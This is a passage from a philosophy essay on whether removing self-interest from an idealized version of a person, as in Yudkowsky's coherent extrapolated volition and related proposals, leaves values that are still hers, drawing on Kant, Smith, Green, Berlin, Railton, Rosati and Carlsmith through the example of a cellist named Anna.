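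The condition is also comparative. People are to become more like the people they wish they were, but the condition does not specify how much more. Someone can wish she were a little more generous without wishing to be a saint.

Under a separate rule, a person's volition should take into account only the desires that she would want it to take into account. The AI would ask whether Fred wants a desire included before asking what Fred's volition favours. The rule allows for people who want to keep a desire but do not want others to act on it. Anna may be happy to love her daughter more than other children, and also think that this love should not influence how a city divides money between schools. She can then ask for it to be left out of that decision without wishing to love her daughter any less. This is similar to a judge stepping down from a case, except that the person herself decides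 when the rule applies.

### What happens to Anna's five attitudes

Yudkowsky proposed CEV for humanity as a whole. But according to LessWrong's reference page, last edited in April 2026, people now often use the term for what an idealized version of a single person would want. We can ask about Anna's CEV in that sense.

Her desire to outrank the colleague is the clearest candidate for removal. She wishes she did not have it, and if that wish survives better information, as Fred's did, the desire should go. Her view of rent control may change as she learns more and thinks longer. If she also wishes to be someone whose opinions about justice do not depend on her bank balance, that is a further reason to remove the influence of the rent on her view. She keeps the view if she would hold it without that influence.

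She does not want to lose her other attitudes. She enjoys comfort, loves her daughter and looks forward to making the recording, and nothing in Yudkowsky's condition requires her to see these as faults. She may have a vague wish to be less selfish, which could reduce the importance she gives to her own comfort, but that depends on what she means by it. If she means that she should give more to charity and complain less about hotel rooms, a helper who made her as concerned for Ben's comfort as for her own would replace her wish with a much more ambitious one.

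The condition can also make a person more self-interested. If Anna wished she were tougher with tenants and less easily moved by hard-luck stories, becoming more the person she wished she were would have this effect. Fred's example does not show this, because Yudkowsky gave him a wish that most readers share.

Combining the wishes of all humanity may reduce self-interest more than each person's wish to be better does. Yudkowsky's AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough, and self-interested wishes often conflict. Anna wants to finish above her colleague, who may well want to finish above Anna. Yudkowsky gives the example of groups that hate each other, such as Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, whose wishes cancel out. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. Parents who each put their own child first could likewise agree that all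 parents should be free to do so, but not on whose child comes first.

This removes nothing from Anna's values. Her wishes are outweighed in the total, as they might be in a vote, but she can still want what she wanted. The total may look rather impartial even if every contributor is partial. In that case, it would be a mistake to conclude that Anna is impartial at heart or that the result describes her.

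A further condition of CEV, that people "had grown up farther together", could affect Anna more directly. Yudkowsky wants to include people's effects on one another, partly to capture social influences that make them nicer. He also allows that the process may exclude some influences as not worth extrapolating, such as the most appealing trash-talk television. If people's own wishes settle which influences count, the standard is still their own. If a programmer chose the people the imagined Anna grew up with because they would make her kind, he would in effect be applying an outside rule.

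### If too few people wish to be better

Yudkowsky discusses the proposal that designers should push coherent extrapolated volition toward good emotions, for instance by extrapolating people's compassion but not their hatred. He replies that a designer who judges compassion good and hatred bad does so with a human mind, and the process is supposed to extrapolate such judgments as part of our wish to be better people. So he prefers to use people's wishes themselves rather than his own guess about which emotions they favour.

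Yudkowsky rejects a proposal to give wiser and kinder people more weight. If programmers defined wisdom and kindness themselves, he says, they would be taking over the world by proxy. And if humanity's best people are not good enough, their values would need extrapolating too, and he then sees no reason not to extrapolate everyone's.

This restraint is risky, because people may not wish to be better. Yudkowsky doubts that most people lack this wish, but he calls his evidence worthless because it is only an impression. Surveys of what people would like to change about themselves can offer better evidence. He considers the possibility that only a fifth of humanity cares about being nice, or would care after extrapolation. The majority might then vote to let people do anything they like with their own computers, including creating and torturing innocent conscious beings. It might even deprive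 the kinder minority of its vote. Yudkowsky accepts that CEV as he describes it does not rule this out, but he thinks anyone prepared to tamper with the process to get the right answer might as well abandon it.

In Yudkowsky's proposal, the programmers may refuse to go ahead. He also considers appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the first attempt were rejected, the programmers could try another starting point, such as an "idealized generic human", perhaps with an initial push toward altruism, or an imaginary civilization of exceptionally nice people. He would allow about three attempts, since many more would amount to searching for the answer the programmers wanted.

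A process that began with a generic human would no longer be meant to represent any particular person's values. The programmers would supply the push toward altruism, whether or not Anna wished for it. Critics of purification warn that the purified Anna would be just such a generic agent. Yudkowsky proposes starting from one only as a fallback, in case the method based on actual people fails.

How selfish a person's extrapolated values would be is still disputed. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, argues that even people widely regarded as evil would probably create a good world if they had all they wanted, could learn any fact and could make themselves wiser. He thinks much of what dictators do comes from the need to stay in power, and that a ruler freed from that need could act on his affection for friends and his sense of beauty. Someone might still want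 to torture a particular enemy forever, but Habryka expects very few people to want to create vast numbers of new victims. He thinks even a tiny amount of concern about suffering would lead most people to avoid causing it on a large scale.

Habryka's argument does not depend much on a wish to be a better person. A man could keep craving admiration and still let almost everyone else flourish. If Habryka is right, a good outcome may not require people to lose their self-interest, which weakens one reason for removing it by an outside rule.

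Several readers disagreed. One argued that a very selfish ruler might keep most of the available resources to prolong his own life and maintain only a small circle of people at his mercy. Another described acquaintances, selected for scholarships partly on their "leadership potential", who enjoy crushing other people's wills and boast of being "cold-blooded killers" in business and amateur sport. These anecdotes concern people who have not gone through any idealization, and Habryka replies that reflection could reliably remove a trait that is common in human nature. But they illustrate a difficulty for the clause, which is that someone proud of his ruthlessness, unlike Anna, who is ashamed of her rivalry, has no wish to be rid of it and may even wish for more.

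### A fallback that removes the selfish parts

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page on the proposal, describes three main directions in which to extrapolate a person: knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and having greater "reflectivity", meaning more self-knowledge and, to some degree, more self-control. The wish to be a better person is no longer a separate item. In one example, a man believes he wants to outlaw green shoes out of the goodness of his heart. If he saw a full record of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness toward people who wear them, and would change his mind.

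Self-knowledge is enough here because the man does not want to make laws out of bitterness. Self-control raises the harder question, which Arbital acknowledges, of which parts of a person should control which others. Greater self-control could help Fred restrain his hatred, or it could help him suppress his last doubts before killing Steve. In the 2004 essay, his wish to hate nobody determined which part should be in control, and something still has to determine this if reflectivity replaces that wish.

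Arbital also proposes a remedy for what it calls the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose that 90 per cent of humanity, even after a fair extrapolation, would endorse a world in which they had rights themselves but could create artificial people and hurt them. The AI would first extrapolate everyone, and then extrapolate the people who contributed to the project, whose joint volition could only approve or reject the result. If it rejected the result, the AI would start again with all existing humans but discard any of their decision processes that, with unchecked power, would neither consult other people's volitions nor care about their welfare. If the contributors' volition rejected the new result too, the AI would shut down.

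Here an outside rule determines what is removed. The designers specify in advance what sort of thing to discard, and the AI discards it even from people who are content with it and would remain so however much they reflected. Whether the rule is applied depends on the contributors' verdict, but someone who took no part in the project has no say in that either.

Arbital defends the rule as a kind of poetic justice. Alice can hardly object if the designers override a part of her that would override everyone else without consulting them. As a reply to Alice, this has some force, because it gives the designers a reason to exclude that part of her that doesn't depend on disliking her aims, and it asks less of her than full impartiality would.

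But the defence concerns whether Alice has a fair complaint, and even if she has none, the remaining values may still not be hers. A prisoner may have no fair complaint about his sentence without having wanted to go to prison. The argument also works best against someone who believes that the powerful may do as they like. A person who is merely indifferent to others need not believe this, so the designers cannot claim to be applying his own principle to him.

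How much of Anna the rule would remove is also unclear, because it depends on what counts as a decision process. If it means her whole way of making decisions, she probably passes, because even with great power she would take some account of Ben and of other people's children. If each of her desires counts separately, few would pass. A desire for a warm room includes no concern for anyone else, and her love of her daughter includes concern for only one other person. The rule would then remove almost as much as a deep purification. The aim in Arbital is to use the smallest filter that will work, so the broader meaning is the more charitable one, but it may be hard to apply to a selfish person who loves his children.

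### Can Anna's wishes bear this much weight?

If CEV relies on people's wishes about their own desires, it needs some justification for giving those wishes a special authority. Carlsmith doubts that one is available. Harriet's sadism toward her co-worker and her wish to be without it are both just desires of hers. He asks why the wish should win simply because its object is another desire. (The philosopher Harry Frankfurt built a theory of the will on desires of this kind.)

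One possible answer is that somebody who acts for Anna should give priority to her wish to be without the desire to outrank her colleague. They must decide which of her desires to act on, and the wish bears on whether anyone should pursue a higher position for her, while the desire concerns the position itself. Giving the wish priority in this decision seems reasonable even if the rivalry was part of her and winning would give her some satisfaction.

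Some wishes to be a better person are too weak to justify overriding the person's other values. If Anna wished on New Year's Day that she cared less about music and more about her garden, that alone should not cancel an ambition she has held for thirty years. Carlsmith similarly doubts that consistency should eliminate a person's other values outright, as many theorists allow, when it could be one consideration among many. Yudkowsky's story avoids this difficulty because Fred's wish grows stronger with time. A helper would have to find out whether Anna's does too.

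People may also have conflicting wishes about which desires to have. Anna wishes she were free of rivalry, but she may also admire musicians who are driven by it and wish to stay as hungry as they are. In that case, there is no single person she wishes she were. If she looks for an ideal procedure to resolve the conflict, she may be just as torn about the procedure. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that cannot agree on a voting system to settle the disagreement by a vote using the best system.

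The best reply is probably to leave such conflicts unresolved. Yudkowsky says that where people's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable or contradictory, the AI should not guess and should keep options open for decisions people have not yet made. Carlsmith himself thinks some indeterminacy may be tolerable, because the many possible idealized versions of a person could still agree on a good deal. None of his plausible idealized selves would devote his resources to eating bricks. Similarly, every plausible idealized Anna might reject spreading lies about the colleague, even if some still enjoyed coming first. The clause would remove less from a divided person than from Fred, which seems right if it is supposed to follow her own wishes.

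A third difficulty is that Anna's wish might be mistaken. Perhaps she wants to lose her rivalry only because a teacher once told her that competitive players produce an ugly tone, which is false. Removing the rivalry would then be like handing Fred box A. Carlsmith points out that if her present wishes determine the procedure that corrects everything else, nothing is left to correct those wishes. He adds that people do question such procedures because of their results. Someone who learns that her preferred way of reflecting would lead her to give up something she cherishes may take this as a reason to distrust that way of reflecting.

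Yudkowsky's partial answer is to take into account what people would want to want if they knew more and thought faster. This is why it matters that Fred's hope survives the loss of his belief in celestial beings. By the same test, Anna's wish should not count if it would vanish when she learned the truth about tone. Yudkowsky also warns of circularity. A person cannot choose her definition of wisdom by asking what she would choose if she were wiser, because the question already uses the word. She can ask what definition she would choose with more knowledge and more time to think, and then put the question again to the person she would become. He insists that the extrapolation must start with the person as she is and build from there.

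Carlsmith thinks the difficulty returns at each stage, because any method of idealizing the wish before we rely on it may contain mistakes of its own. If ten copies of him considered the question for a thousand years, he would still want to know why there were not a hundred copies, or another group to check their work. Any stopping point seems arbitrary, and letting the procedure approve itself is too easy a test, as the example of the brainwashed paperclip maximizer shows.

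In the discussion below Carlsmith's essay, a reader suggests proceeding by small steps, with the person at each stage deciding how to take the next. Carlsmith agrees that this is a reasonable process to trust over one's present self. It may not define what Anna should value, but it would help in practice to correct her most obvious mistakes. The reader warns that even simple steps can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires. Anna might agree to become slightly less competitive, and the resulting Anna might agree to become a little less competitive still, until she no longer cared who made the recording. Each Anna would have approved the next, though the original might have refused the total change. Tracking the distance from the original, as Yudkowsky recommends, would at least reveal this gradual shift.

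Carlsmith thinks that a person's wishes may not yet settle who she would ideally be, and that she has to settle this partly by choosing. A friend of his worried that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend would be free to reject that self, whatever procedure had produced it. Yudkowsky also denies that the output of CEV has any moral authority, and he says that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. If they are right, Anna still has to decide whether to give up her rivalry, even if the prediction that she would give it up is accurate. An AI that acted on the prediction would be relying on a decision she had not yet made.

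## The claim that the impartial self is the real self

Some philosophers think that Anna's real self is her capacity to judge her own desires, and that removing her self-interest would take away something that was never fully hers. If they are right, losing it doesn't threaten her. The more impartial her values become, the more they are her own, at least in the sense that they belong to her real self.

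### Kant's authentic self

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) starts from a difference people can notice in their own minds between the sensations and desires they passively receive and the reasoning they do themselves. Kant adds that nobody could reason while believing that something outside her reason was steering her conclusions, because she would then have to attribute them to an impulse and not to her own judgment. Anyone who deliberates must therefore regard herself as the author of the principles she acts on.

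Kant thinks a person can see herself in two ways. As part of nature, she has desires with causes, and her behaviour follows from them. As a reasoning being, she gives herself the law of acting only on principles that she could also will as laws for everybody. She is autonomous when she follows this law. When a desire settles what she does, Kant thinks an "alien impulse" governs her will by way of her nature. He concludes that the reasoning will is her "authentic self", or "proper self" in an older translation. She does not ascribe her inclinations to this self and is not responsible for having them, but she is responsible for indulging them at the expense of reason's law.

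This seems to describe Anna's rivalry well. When she hears that her colleague has won a prize, she feels envy before she has thought about anything, without choosing to. But she does choose whether to tell the conductor about the colleague's wrong notes.

Kant also appeals to ordinary experience. He claims that even the most wicked scoundrel, when shown examples of honesty, steadfastness, sympathy and general benevolence, wishes that he were like that too. His inclinations prevent it, and he wishes to be free of them. He cannot expect this wish to gratify any of his desires, since he wants to escape those desires. Kant infers that the scoundrel is looking at himself from the standpoint of reason, where he believes himself to be the better person. On this view, he already wills his duty as a reasoning being. Yudkowsky's concept of "humane", which means what humans wish they were, relies on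 a similar wish but does not require this further claim.

Kant counts unselfish desires as inclinations along with selfish ones, since Anna's pity for Ben comes to her just as her envy does. He holds that she should promote other people's happiness because a principle that excluded it could not be a universal law, not because their happiness happens to matter to her. Removing everything that Kant assigns to nature would therefore take away her pity along with her wish for comfort, and it is hard to say what would remain. Kant concedes that when he sets aside everything belonging to the world of the senses, he is left with a "something" that he knows no further and the bare requirement that principles be fit to serve as laws. That may be enough to test the principles Anna acts on, but it could not give her a reason to play the cello.

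### Smith's judge and the person judged

Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) also divides the person in two, but it traces the division to growing up among other people. Smith argues that a human being who grew up alone would have joys, fears and appetites, but would no more ask whether they were fitting than whether his face was handsome. In company, other people act as his mirror. He sees which of his passions they approve of and which they dislike, and he learns to look at his own conduct as they would. When Smith examines his own conduct, he writes, "I divide myself, as it were, into two persons", the judge and the person being judged.

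Ben-Moshe borrows Smith's reason for putting an imagined judge inside the person, which is that people want to deserve approval and actual spectators often get things wrong. If spectators applaud a man for something he never did, he knows that they are really applauding somebody else.

This imagined judge also corrects for perspective. Smith observes that the woods and mountains outside seem no larger than the little window he writes beside, and that he can compare their true sizes only by imagining himself somewhere else. Our own interests look larger than other people's for the same reason. A humane European who expected to lose his little finger tomorrow would lie awake, but he would sleep soundly after an earthquake had destroyed China. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those people to save the finger. Smith thinks love of humanity is too weak to explain this horror.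 He credits conscience, along with a love of what is honourable and of the dignity of our own characters. So a person listens to the impartial judge partly because she cares what sort of person she is, which is some reason to call its verdicts hers.

But Smith calls the self who acts, not the judge, "the person whom I properly call myself". A wise man with long practice in self-command may adopt the judge's feelings so thoroughly that he "almost" becomes the impartial spectator. Yet in the first agony of losing a leg, even he sees his misfortune from his own point of view and the judge's at once, and he struggles to keep to the judge's. On this account, nobody starts out as an impartial spectator, and only a few people come close after years of effort.

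### Green and the self that a person has yet to realize

The Oxford philosopher T. H. Green (1836–82) connected the person much more closely with an impartial self. He was an idealist, who thought reality depends on mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hill Green* explains, he believed that individual minds are parts of a single consciousness, much as the stages of a life are parts of that life. He also held that a person's good is self-realization, the perfecting of her nature as a moral agent, which requires pursuing a good she shares with others. St. John (2021), in *The Common Good, Freedom, and the State*, adds that a good action, for Green, is one through which a person seeks to realize her permanent, best self as a free and rational consciousness. According to *Green's theory of the common good* (2001), he thought of moral activity as "self-disinterested" but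 also treated the common good as a principle of personal moral growth.

The comparison with the stages of a life suggests a very ambitious defence of purification. Anna does not feel robbed when she practises on Tuesday to play well on Saturday, because both days are hers. If she and Ben are related in the same way, a lower rent for Ben is no loss to her real self, and caring about his comfort as much as her own is only good sense.

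However, Green's main argument for the single consciousness concerns knowledge. He thought that an individual could be systematically mistaken, and that this made sense only if the mistake would show up in some larger mind. Even if that is correct, it does not follow that Anna wills whatever the larger mind wills. In *Green's Ethics*, a critical article of 1884, Sidgwick took self-realization, as Green described it, to be the realization of a divine principle in man, and questioned how philosophy could establish this relation between man and God. If what Anna realizes is divine, it is also unclear why she should call it herself.

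### The argument and its premises

Kant, Smith and Green disagree about a good deal, but a defender of purification can draw a simple argument from them.

1. Anna is the part of her that judges her impulses.
2. The part of her that judges is impartial.
3. Therefore, impartial values are Anna's own.

This would only show that impartial values are among Anna's values. To justify removing the others, the defender must also hold that Anna is only the part of her that judges, so that her other desires are hers only in the way a headache is.

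### Is Anna the part that judges?

Anna's rivalry with her colleague makes it plausible that the impartial self is the real self. When she catches herself enjoying a bad review of her colleague, she is ashamed, and the shame seems closer to who she is than the enjoyment. People who have acted from a motive they dislike often say afterwards that they were not themselves. Anna's judgment is also steadier than her impulses, since the envy may fade by evening but she has thought envy petty for years.

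Yet Anna is ashamed of her envy because it is hers, and nobody is ashamed of a stranger's envy. Kant could reply that she is responsible only for indulging it, but she may feel ashamed even if she never acts on it. Her love of music raises a different difficulty. Suppose it began when she first heard a cello at age eight. She did not reason her way to it, so by Kant's standard it falls outside her real self, as hunger and envy do, but few things are more obviously hers.

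Smith's account of how people acquire the judge gives little reason to think it is the original core of a person, since someone who grew up alone would have the passions but not the judge. Even in adults, the judge depends on other people's support, and Smith thinks an innocent man can begin to doubt his own verdict when everybody else condemns him. He mentions Jean Calas, whom the authorities in Toulouse executed for supposedly murdering his son. At the end, Calas seemed to mind the disgrace more than the cruelty of the punishment.

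It is easier to defend the weaker claim that Anna's judgment is an important part of her and that, when it conflicts with an impulse, it often represents her better. That would support removing such conflicts, but not removing desires that are compatible with her judgment.

### Does the part that judges have to be impartial?

Anna often judges her impulses without taking up the impartial standpoint of a stranger. When she feels like skipping practice, she reminds herself that she will never make the recording that way, judging a passing wish by a personal project. When she snaps at her daughter, she is ashamed because this is her own child, who should be able to count on her patience.

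A follower of Kant could reply that only Anna's moral judgments come from pure reason, and that in the other cases one inclination is merely correcting another. But this reply weakens the argument for identifying Anna with her moral reason. That argument drew on the experience of standing back from an impulse, and she has much the same experience when she stands back for the sake of her career.

The defender might then consider only Anna's moral judgments. These may well be impartial, in that she would make the same judgment about anybody in the same position. But the values she judges acceptable need not give everybody equal weight. Anna thinks that parents should put their own children first, and she applies this to Ben as readily as to herself. Kant's test probably allows her principle too, since she can will that all parents act on it.

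Smith agrees with her about parents. He thinks that a man who grieved no more for his own son than for another man's would strike us as a bad father, and that too little parental feeling offends us far more than too much. He is arguing against Stoics such as Epictetus, who advised people to respond to the loss of a wife or son as they would to a neighbour's loss. Smith considers poets and novelists much better teachers on this subject than the Stoics.

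The argument fails because it uses "impartial" in two senses. Anna's judgment is impartial when she takes no side between one person and another. The values the conclusion attributes to her are impartial in a stronger sense, since they give her daughter no more weight than any other child. Like Firth's observer, she can judge without taking sides and still approve of mothers who favor their own children.

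If Anna followed Smith's spectator throughout, she would complain less about money, because the spectator has little sympathy with people who make much of their own discomforts. She would probably keep her plan for the recording, because Smith traces the desire to excel to admiration for excellence in others. But she would stop running down her colleague, since Smith writes with distaste of poets who form cabals to damage their rivals' reputations. She would be fairer than she is now, but still a cellist who puts her daughter first.

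### Berlin's objection

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a lecture given at Oxford in 1958, Isaiah Berlin (1969) attacked the idea of a higher self. He distinguished negative freedom, which is freedom from interference by others, from positive freedom, which is being one's own master. If a person can be a slave to his passions, there must be some other self that ought to be in charge. Philosophers have identified this self with reason or with the person at his best, and some have then enlarged it into a church, a state, or a society of the living, the dead and the unborn. Berlin's criticism could also apply to Green's single consciousness.

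Berlin accepts that coercing people for their own good can sometimes be justified. Suppose a city taxes Anna's rent to pay for other children's schools, and she protests. An official might justify the tax in this way by telling her that it is just, that she has to pay it anyway, and that she would agree if she were wiser. But if he says that she has already agreed, because her real self wants the tax, and that nobody is forcing her, he commits what Berlin calls a "monstrous impersonation". He treats what Anna would choose if she were something she is not, or not yet, as what she is actually choosing. Berlin warns that somebody who believes this can ignore people's wishes, and even torture them, in the name of their real selves.

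He charges that identifying the person with such a self is both mistaken and dangerous. The two charges need separate replies, because a false belief may be harmless and a tyrant may use a true one.

### Whether the identification is false

A defender can answer the charge of falsehood with the example of Fred and the two boxes. Saying that Fred wants box B ascribes to him a choice he would make only if he knew more. This is hardly a monstrous impersonation, because the choice follows from a desire he already has. Kant's defender can say something similar about the scoundrel. The scoundrel actually wishes to be rid of his inclinations, so nobody has to invent a better man and attribute that man's wishes to him.

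The reply is convincing only where the person has such a wish. Anna wishes to be rid of her rivalry, and she could use her standard of justice to correct her view of rent control, but she doesn't wish to love her daughter less. The scoundrel might not want that kind of impartiality either, since he could admire honesty and general benevolence without wishing to care equally about every child. Kant also gives no evidence that every scoundrel would react as he describes. Psychologists have found that many people believe in a morally good true self, but this doesn't show that the belief is true.

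Some wishes to be rid of a desire are suspect. Berlin compares training oneself not to want what one cannot get with treating a wounded leg by cutting it off. If Anna wants to stop caring about rank only because she keeps coming second, her wish may be sour grapes, and it would be odd to attribute it to her real self.

A defender could also draw on Green's word "realization" and describe the impartial self as someone Anna could become. This avoids the charge of impersonation, because it no longer confuses what she would choose with what she is choosing. But it gives up the claim that impartial values are already hers, so Anna would need some other reason to become that person.

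### Whether it is dangerous

Believing in a real self does not commit anyone to coercion, and Kant's version seems to rule much of it out. If what matters about Anna is that she gives herself the law, somebody who forces her to act well bypasses the very capacity he claims to respect. Berlin himself quotes Kant's opinion that paternalism is the greatest despotism imaginable. Green did want the state to do more for its citizens, but the causes listed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include compulsory primary schooling, scholarships for the working classes and university education for women. (They also include temperance, of which Berlin might have been more suspicious.)

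Berlin also admits that a tyrant can misuse negative freedom in the same way, by declaring that only the real self has a right to be left alone. He claims that the idea of self-mastery has been easier to misuse, because it already suggests a person divided against himself. That may be true historically, but it is a reason to be careful with the doctrine and does not refute it.

These replies do not address a danger that exists even without force. If Anna's real self is impartial by definition, a theorist can always attribute her protests to her lower self and never have to count them as evidence that he has misdescribed her. If she fell into a coma and a trustee gave her daughter's school fees to needier children, he would not have coerced her, and the money might do more good there. But he could not honestly claim to have acted on her values without asking whether she could, after waking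 and hearing his reasons, see the gift as something she wanted. If he says that her answer makes no difference, nobody can check his claim about her values.

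## Alienation: whether the person could recognize and care about the purified values

After waking from her coma, Anna might understand the trustee's reasons for giving away the school fees. The other children did need the money, and she bears them no ill will. But if no honest explanation could make her want the money given away, she would be alienated from the values he ascribed to her. Many philosophers would take that as strong evidence that the values were never hers.

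### Why a person's good has to engage her

Railton stated the requirement behind this objection in "Facts and Values", published the same year as "Moral Realism". He held that whatever is good for a person in itself must have some connection with what that person would find compelling or attractive, at least if rational and aware. He thought a conception of someone's good would be "intolerably alienated" if it allowed that good not to engage the person even if rational and aware.

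Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, supports the requirement by arguing that we should judge how well a life is going for the person who lives it by criteria that are in some sense hers, and that ends completely alien to her own cannot provide them. Not everyone agrees. One might think, for instance, that friendship is good even for a man who is temperamentally incapable of caring about it. But the requirement is more plausible for a person's values than for her good. Perhaps something can benefit Anna without ever appealing to her, but it is hard to see how she could value it.

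In Railton's view, the requirement does not apply to morality, since a moral demand may give a rational person no reason to obey it. Purified values could therefore fail the requirement and still be the right ones for a trustee to act on, but the trustee couldn't say that they were Anna's.

The objection to purification has two premises.

1. A value is Anna's only if she could care about it as she is, or as she would be under conditions she accepts.
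2. Once a theorist has removed her special concern for herself, her daughter and her projects, she could not care about the remaining values, either as she is or under conditions she accepts.
3. Therefore, the remaining values are not hers.

Under the first premise, Fred can want box B, because he would gladly accept the condition of knowing where the diamond is. Under the same premise, the fact that the purified Anna cares very much about the purified values does not answer the objection. The theorist has removed concerns that a rational and aware Anna would still have, and she never agreed to that.

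The second premise is more doubtful. Anna already cares about most of what is on the purified list. She wants children to flourish, she would be sorry to hear that Ben's flat was cold, and she would be glad if anybody recorded the composer well. But she may be unable to accept the weight each of these values has, and the absence of the things that matter most to her. So the objection has to be about the whole ranking rather than the individual values.

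### Rosati on the authority of the informed self

Rosati (1995) develops the objection most fully in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*. She criticizes theories that give a person complete information but need not remove any self-interest. She argues that even this improvement can produce someone whose wishes have no authority over the original person.

Rosati's requirement has two levels. Something is good for a person only if she would care about it under the ideal conditions, and only if, in an ordinary good state, it would matter to her that she would. Norlin (1995), a reviewer of Rosati's article, explains that in this ordinary state she is free of emotional distress and knows the available information. She must care at least somewhat that under the ideal conditions she would want the thing for herself as she actually is, even if the thing itself still does not move her.

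The wishes of a person's informed self may have no authority over her, because information changes the person who takes it in. Norlin describes someone who freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how much this hurts them, her informed self must be able to empathize with them. If the actual person lacks empathy, she may not be moved by what a more sensitive self wants, any more than a person who hates chocolate has to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to. She may reply that the informed person is not really her. Noggle quotes a blunter reply from the philosopher Mark Johnston, who says that someone told how an ideal observer's evaluation differs from his own can answer "So what?" without showing any contempt for reason.

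Norlin thinks it is an empirical question whether real people would be so indifferent. Rosati is also less sure of this argument than the chocolate example suggests. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, points out that Rosati does not require the informed self to be the same person in the ordinary sense. She allows that its reactions can have authority as long as its standpoint addresses the concerns that led the person to seek a wider view. She still worries that such a thorough change of personality may introduce traits the person would find repugnant.

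Her concession suggests testing a purification by whether it addresses concerns the person already has about her values. Anna suspects that the rent has influenced her opinion of rent control, and she is ashamed of her rivalry. This gives her some reason to listen to a standpoint free of both. But she was never worried about loving her daughter too much, so these concerns give her no reason to listen to a theorist who treats that love as one more bias.

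Rosati also argues that a fully informed adviser is impossible. A person can choose between liquorice and peach ice cream without changing her tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness requires different sensibilities, because each life develops some and stifles others. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change to suit each one, and would have no personality of her own from which to prefer either. Sobel had raised much the same difficulty the year before in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine.

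The argument is a problem for purification even if Norlin is right. An adviser deciding whether Anna should keep her special love for her daughter ought to know what that love is like. If the adviser still feels it fully, the theorist has not purified her. If she only remembers it, she is like someone who recalls once adoring a piece of music but can no longer hear what she adored in it. The actual Anna is not much better placed, because she has never loved all children equally. So neither can claim to have compared the two lives fairly.

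### Galaxy Joe and the retreat from full information

Galaxy Joe, an enhanced version of Joe in Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values*, shows how far alienation can go. He tries to explain why he values flowing patterns of light by saying that they are a bit like happiness, and he mentions abstract jazz. When the original Joe asks whether the patterns are conscious, the closest short answer is no. Joe can create either a world of these patterns or one in which happy puppies play in the grass, and he can see the appeal of the puppies. Galaxy Joe gravely warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Joe would agree if he went through the same enhancement, but that gives him little reason to agree now unless he trusts the process.

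The actual Anna can understand the purified Anna's values and lacks only the inclination to rank things that way. Her alienation is therefore milder than Joe's, but easier to dismiss. Because she can see why other people's children matter, a theorist may attribute her refusal to selfishness.

Some philosophers avoid galaxy Joe by requiring less information. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes informed preferences, which people can form from accurate information and careful judgment, from ideal preferences, which they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He defends theories based on informed preferences and considers those based on ideal preferences untenable. The amount of information needed may depend on the person and the choice. Norlin thinks Rosati might accept something similar if "full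 information" meant everything a person is capable of knowing.

This makes it much more likely that Anna could recognize the result, but it leaves open what a theorist should do about her self-interest, which accurate information may not change. Fumagalli mentions, without taking a side, a separate proposal by the economist John Harsanyi to exclude antisocial preferences "such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". This outside rule would probably remove Anna's rivalry and leave her other desires alone. She wants to lose the rivalry anyway, so she would hardly be alienated from the values that remained, even though the rule was not her own.

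Zhuang (2025) argues in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that Railton's own account, in which the improved person is fully rational and fully informed, faces a further difficulty. In the example, David is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, though there is only boring news. He does not know about a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang sees three possible answers to whether an idealized David would want him to go to the festival.

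- We cannot tell. Then the account rests on whatever David thinks is good for him, and becomes circular.
- We can tell, because David is already a fan of music. Then the advice has force for him, but his good depends on his present state of mind, and Railton wanted it to be independent of that.
- We can tell, because the idealization would turn him into a fan. Then David as he is may feel nothing about music, and Zhuang sees no reason for him to go.

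The second possibility may be a problem for Railton's theory, but it isn't one for a theory of Anna's values, because her values can hardly be independent of what she cares about. The third is a problem for purification. Zhuang's argument there seems too quick, because David might start enjoying himself ten minutes after he arrives, and then the festival would have been good for him. But nobody expects Anna to come to love all children equally in one evening.

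### What kind of person to be

If values must engage a person as she is, she may seem unable to ask whether she should be different. Rosati raises this difficulty for full-information theories. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu, 1997) presents Rosati as arguing that these theories identify a person with her current system of motives, though she may have ideals that conflict with it. Someone who asks what kind of person to be is questioning those motives, so she does not want an answer that takes them for granted.

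Beaulieu replies that Anna's ideals are part of the system. Her wish to be free of rivalry is as much a present motive as the rivalry, so an account that starts from her motives can use the wish to criticize the rivalry. This seems right, and it means the engagement requirement does not require her to stay as she is.

Buss adds in *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency* that a person who holds an ideal endorses a way of being and also assumes that it is actually good. That assumption leaves her open to argument. If Anna wants to be a fair landlady because she thinks fairness is good, someone can show her that fairness requires more than she supposed, and she may come to care about things she now ignores.

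But Buss's examples of ideals include being a good enough friend, parent, neighbour or teacher, and most of these are ideals for someone in a relationship with particular people. A mother who wants to be a better mother does not usually want her child to matter less to her. Anna's ideals could support removing the rivalry and perhaps the influence of the rent, but they offer much less support for removing her partial concern.

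Beaulieu also argues that becoming fully informed changes a person in beneficial ways, so her informed judgments keep their authority. Extending this claim to purification would require a standard for what counts as beneficial. If the standard is the purified Anna's, she is merely approving of the process that made her. By the actual Anna's standard, losing her love for her daughter would count as a harm.

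### Asking the improved self for advice

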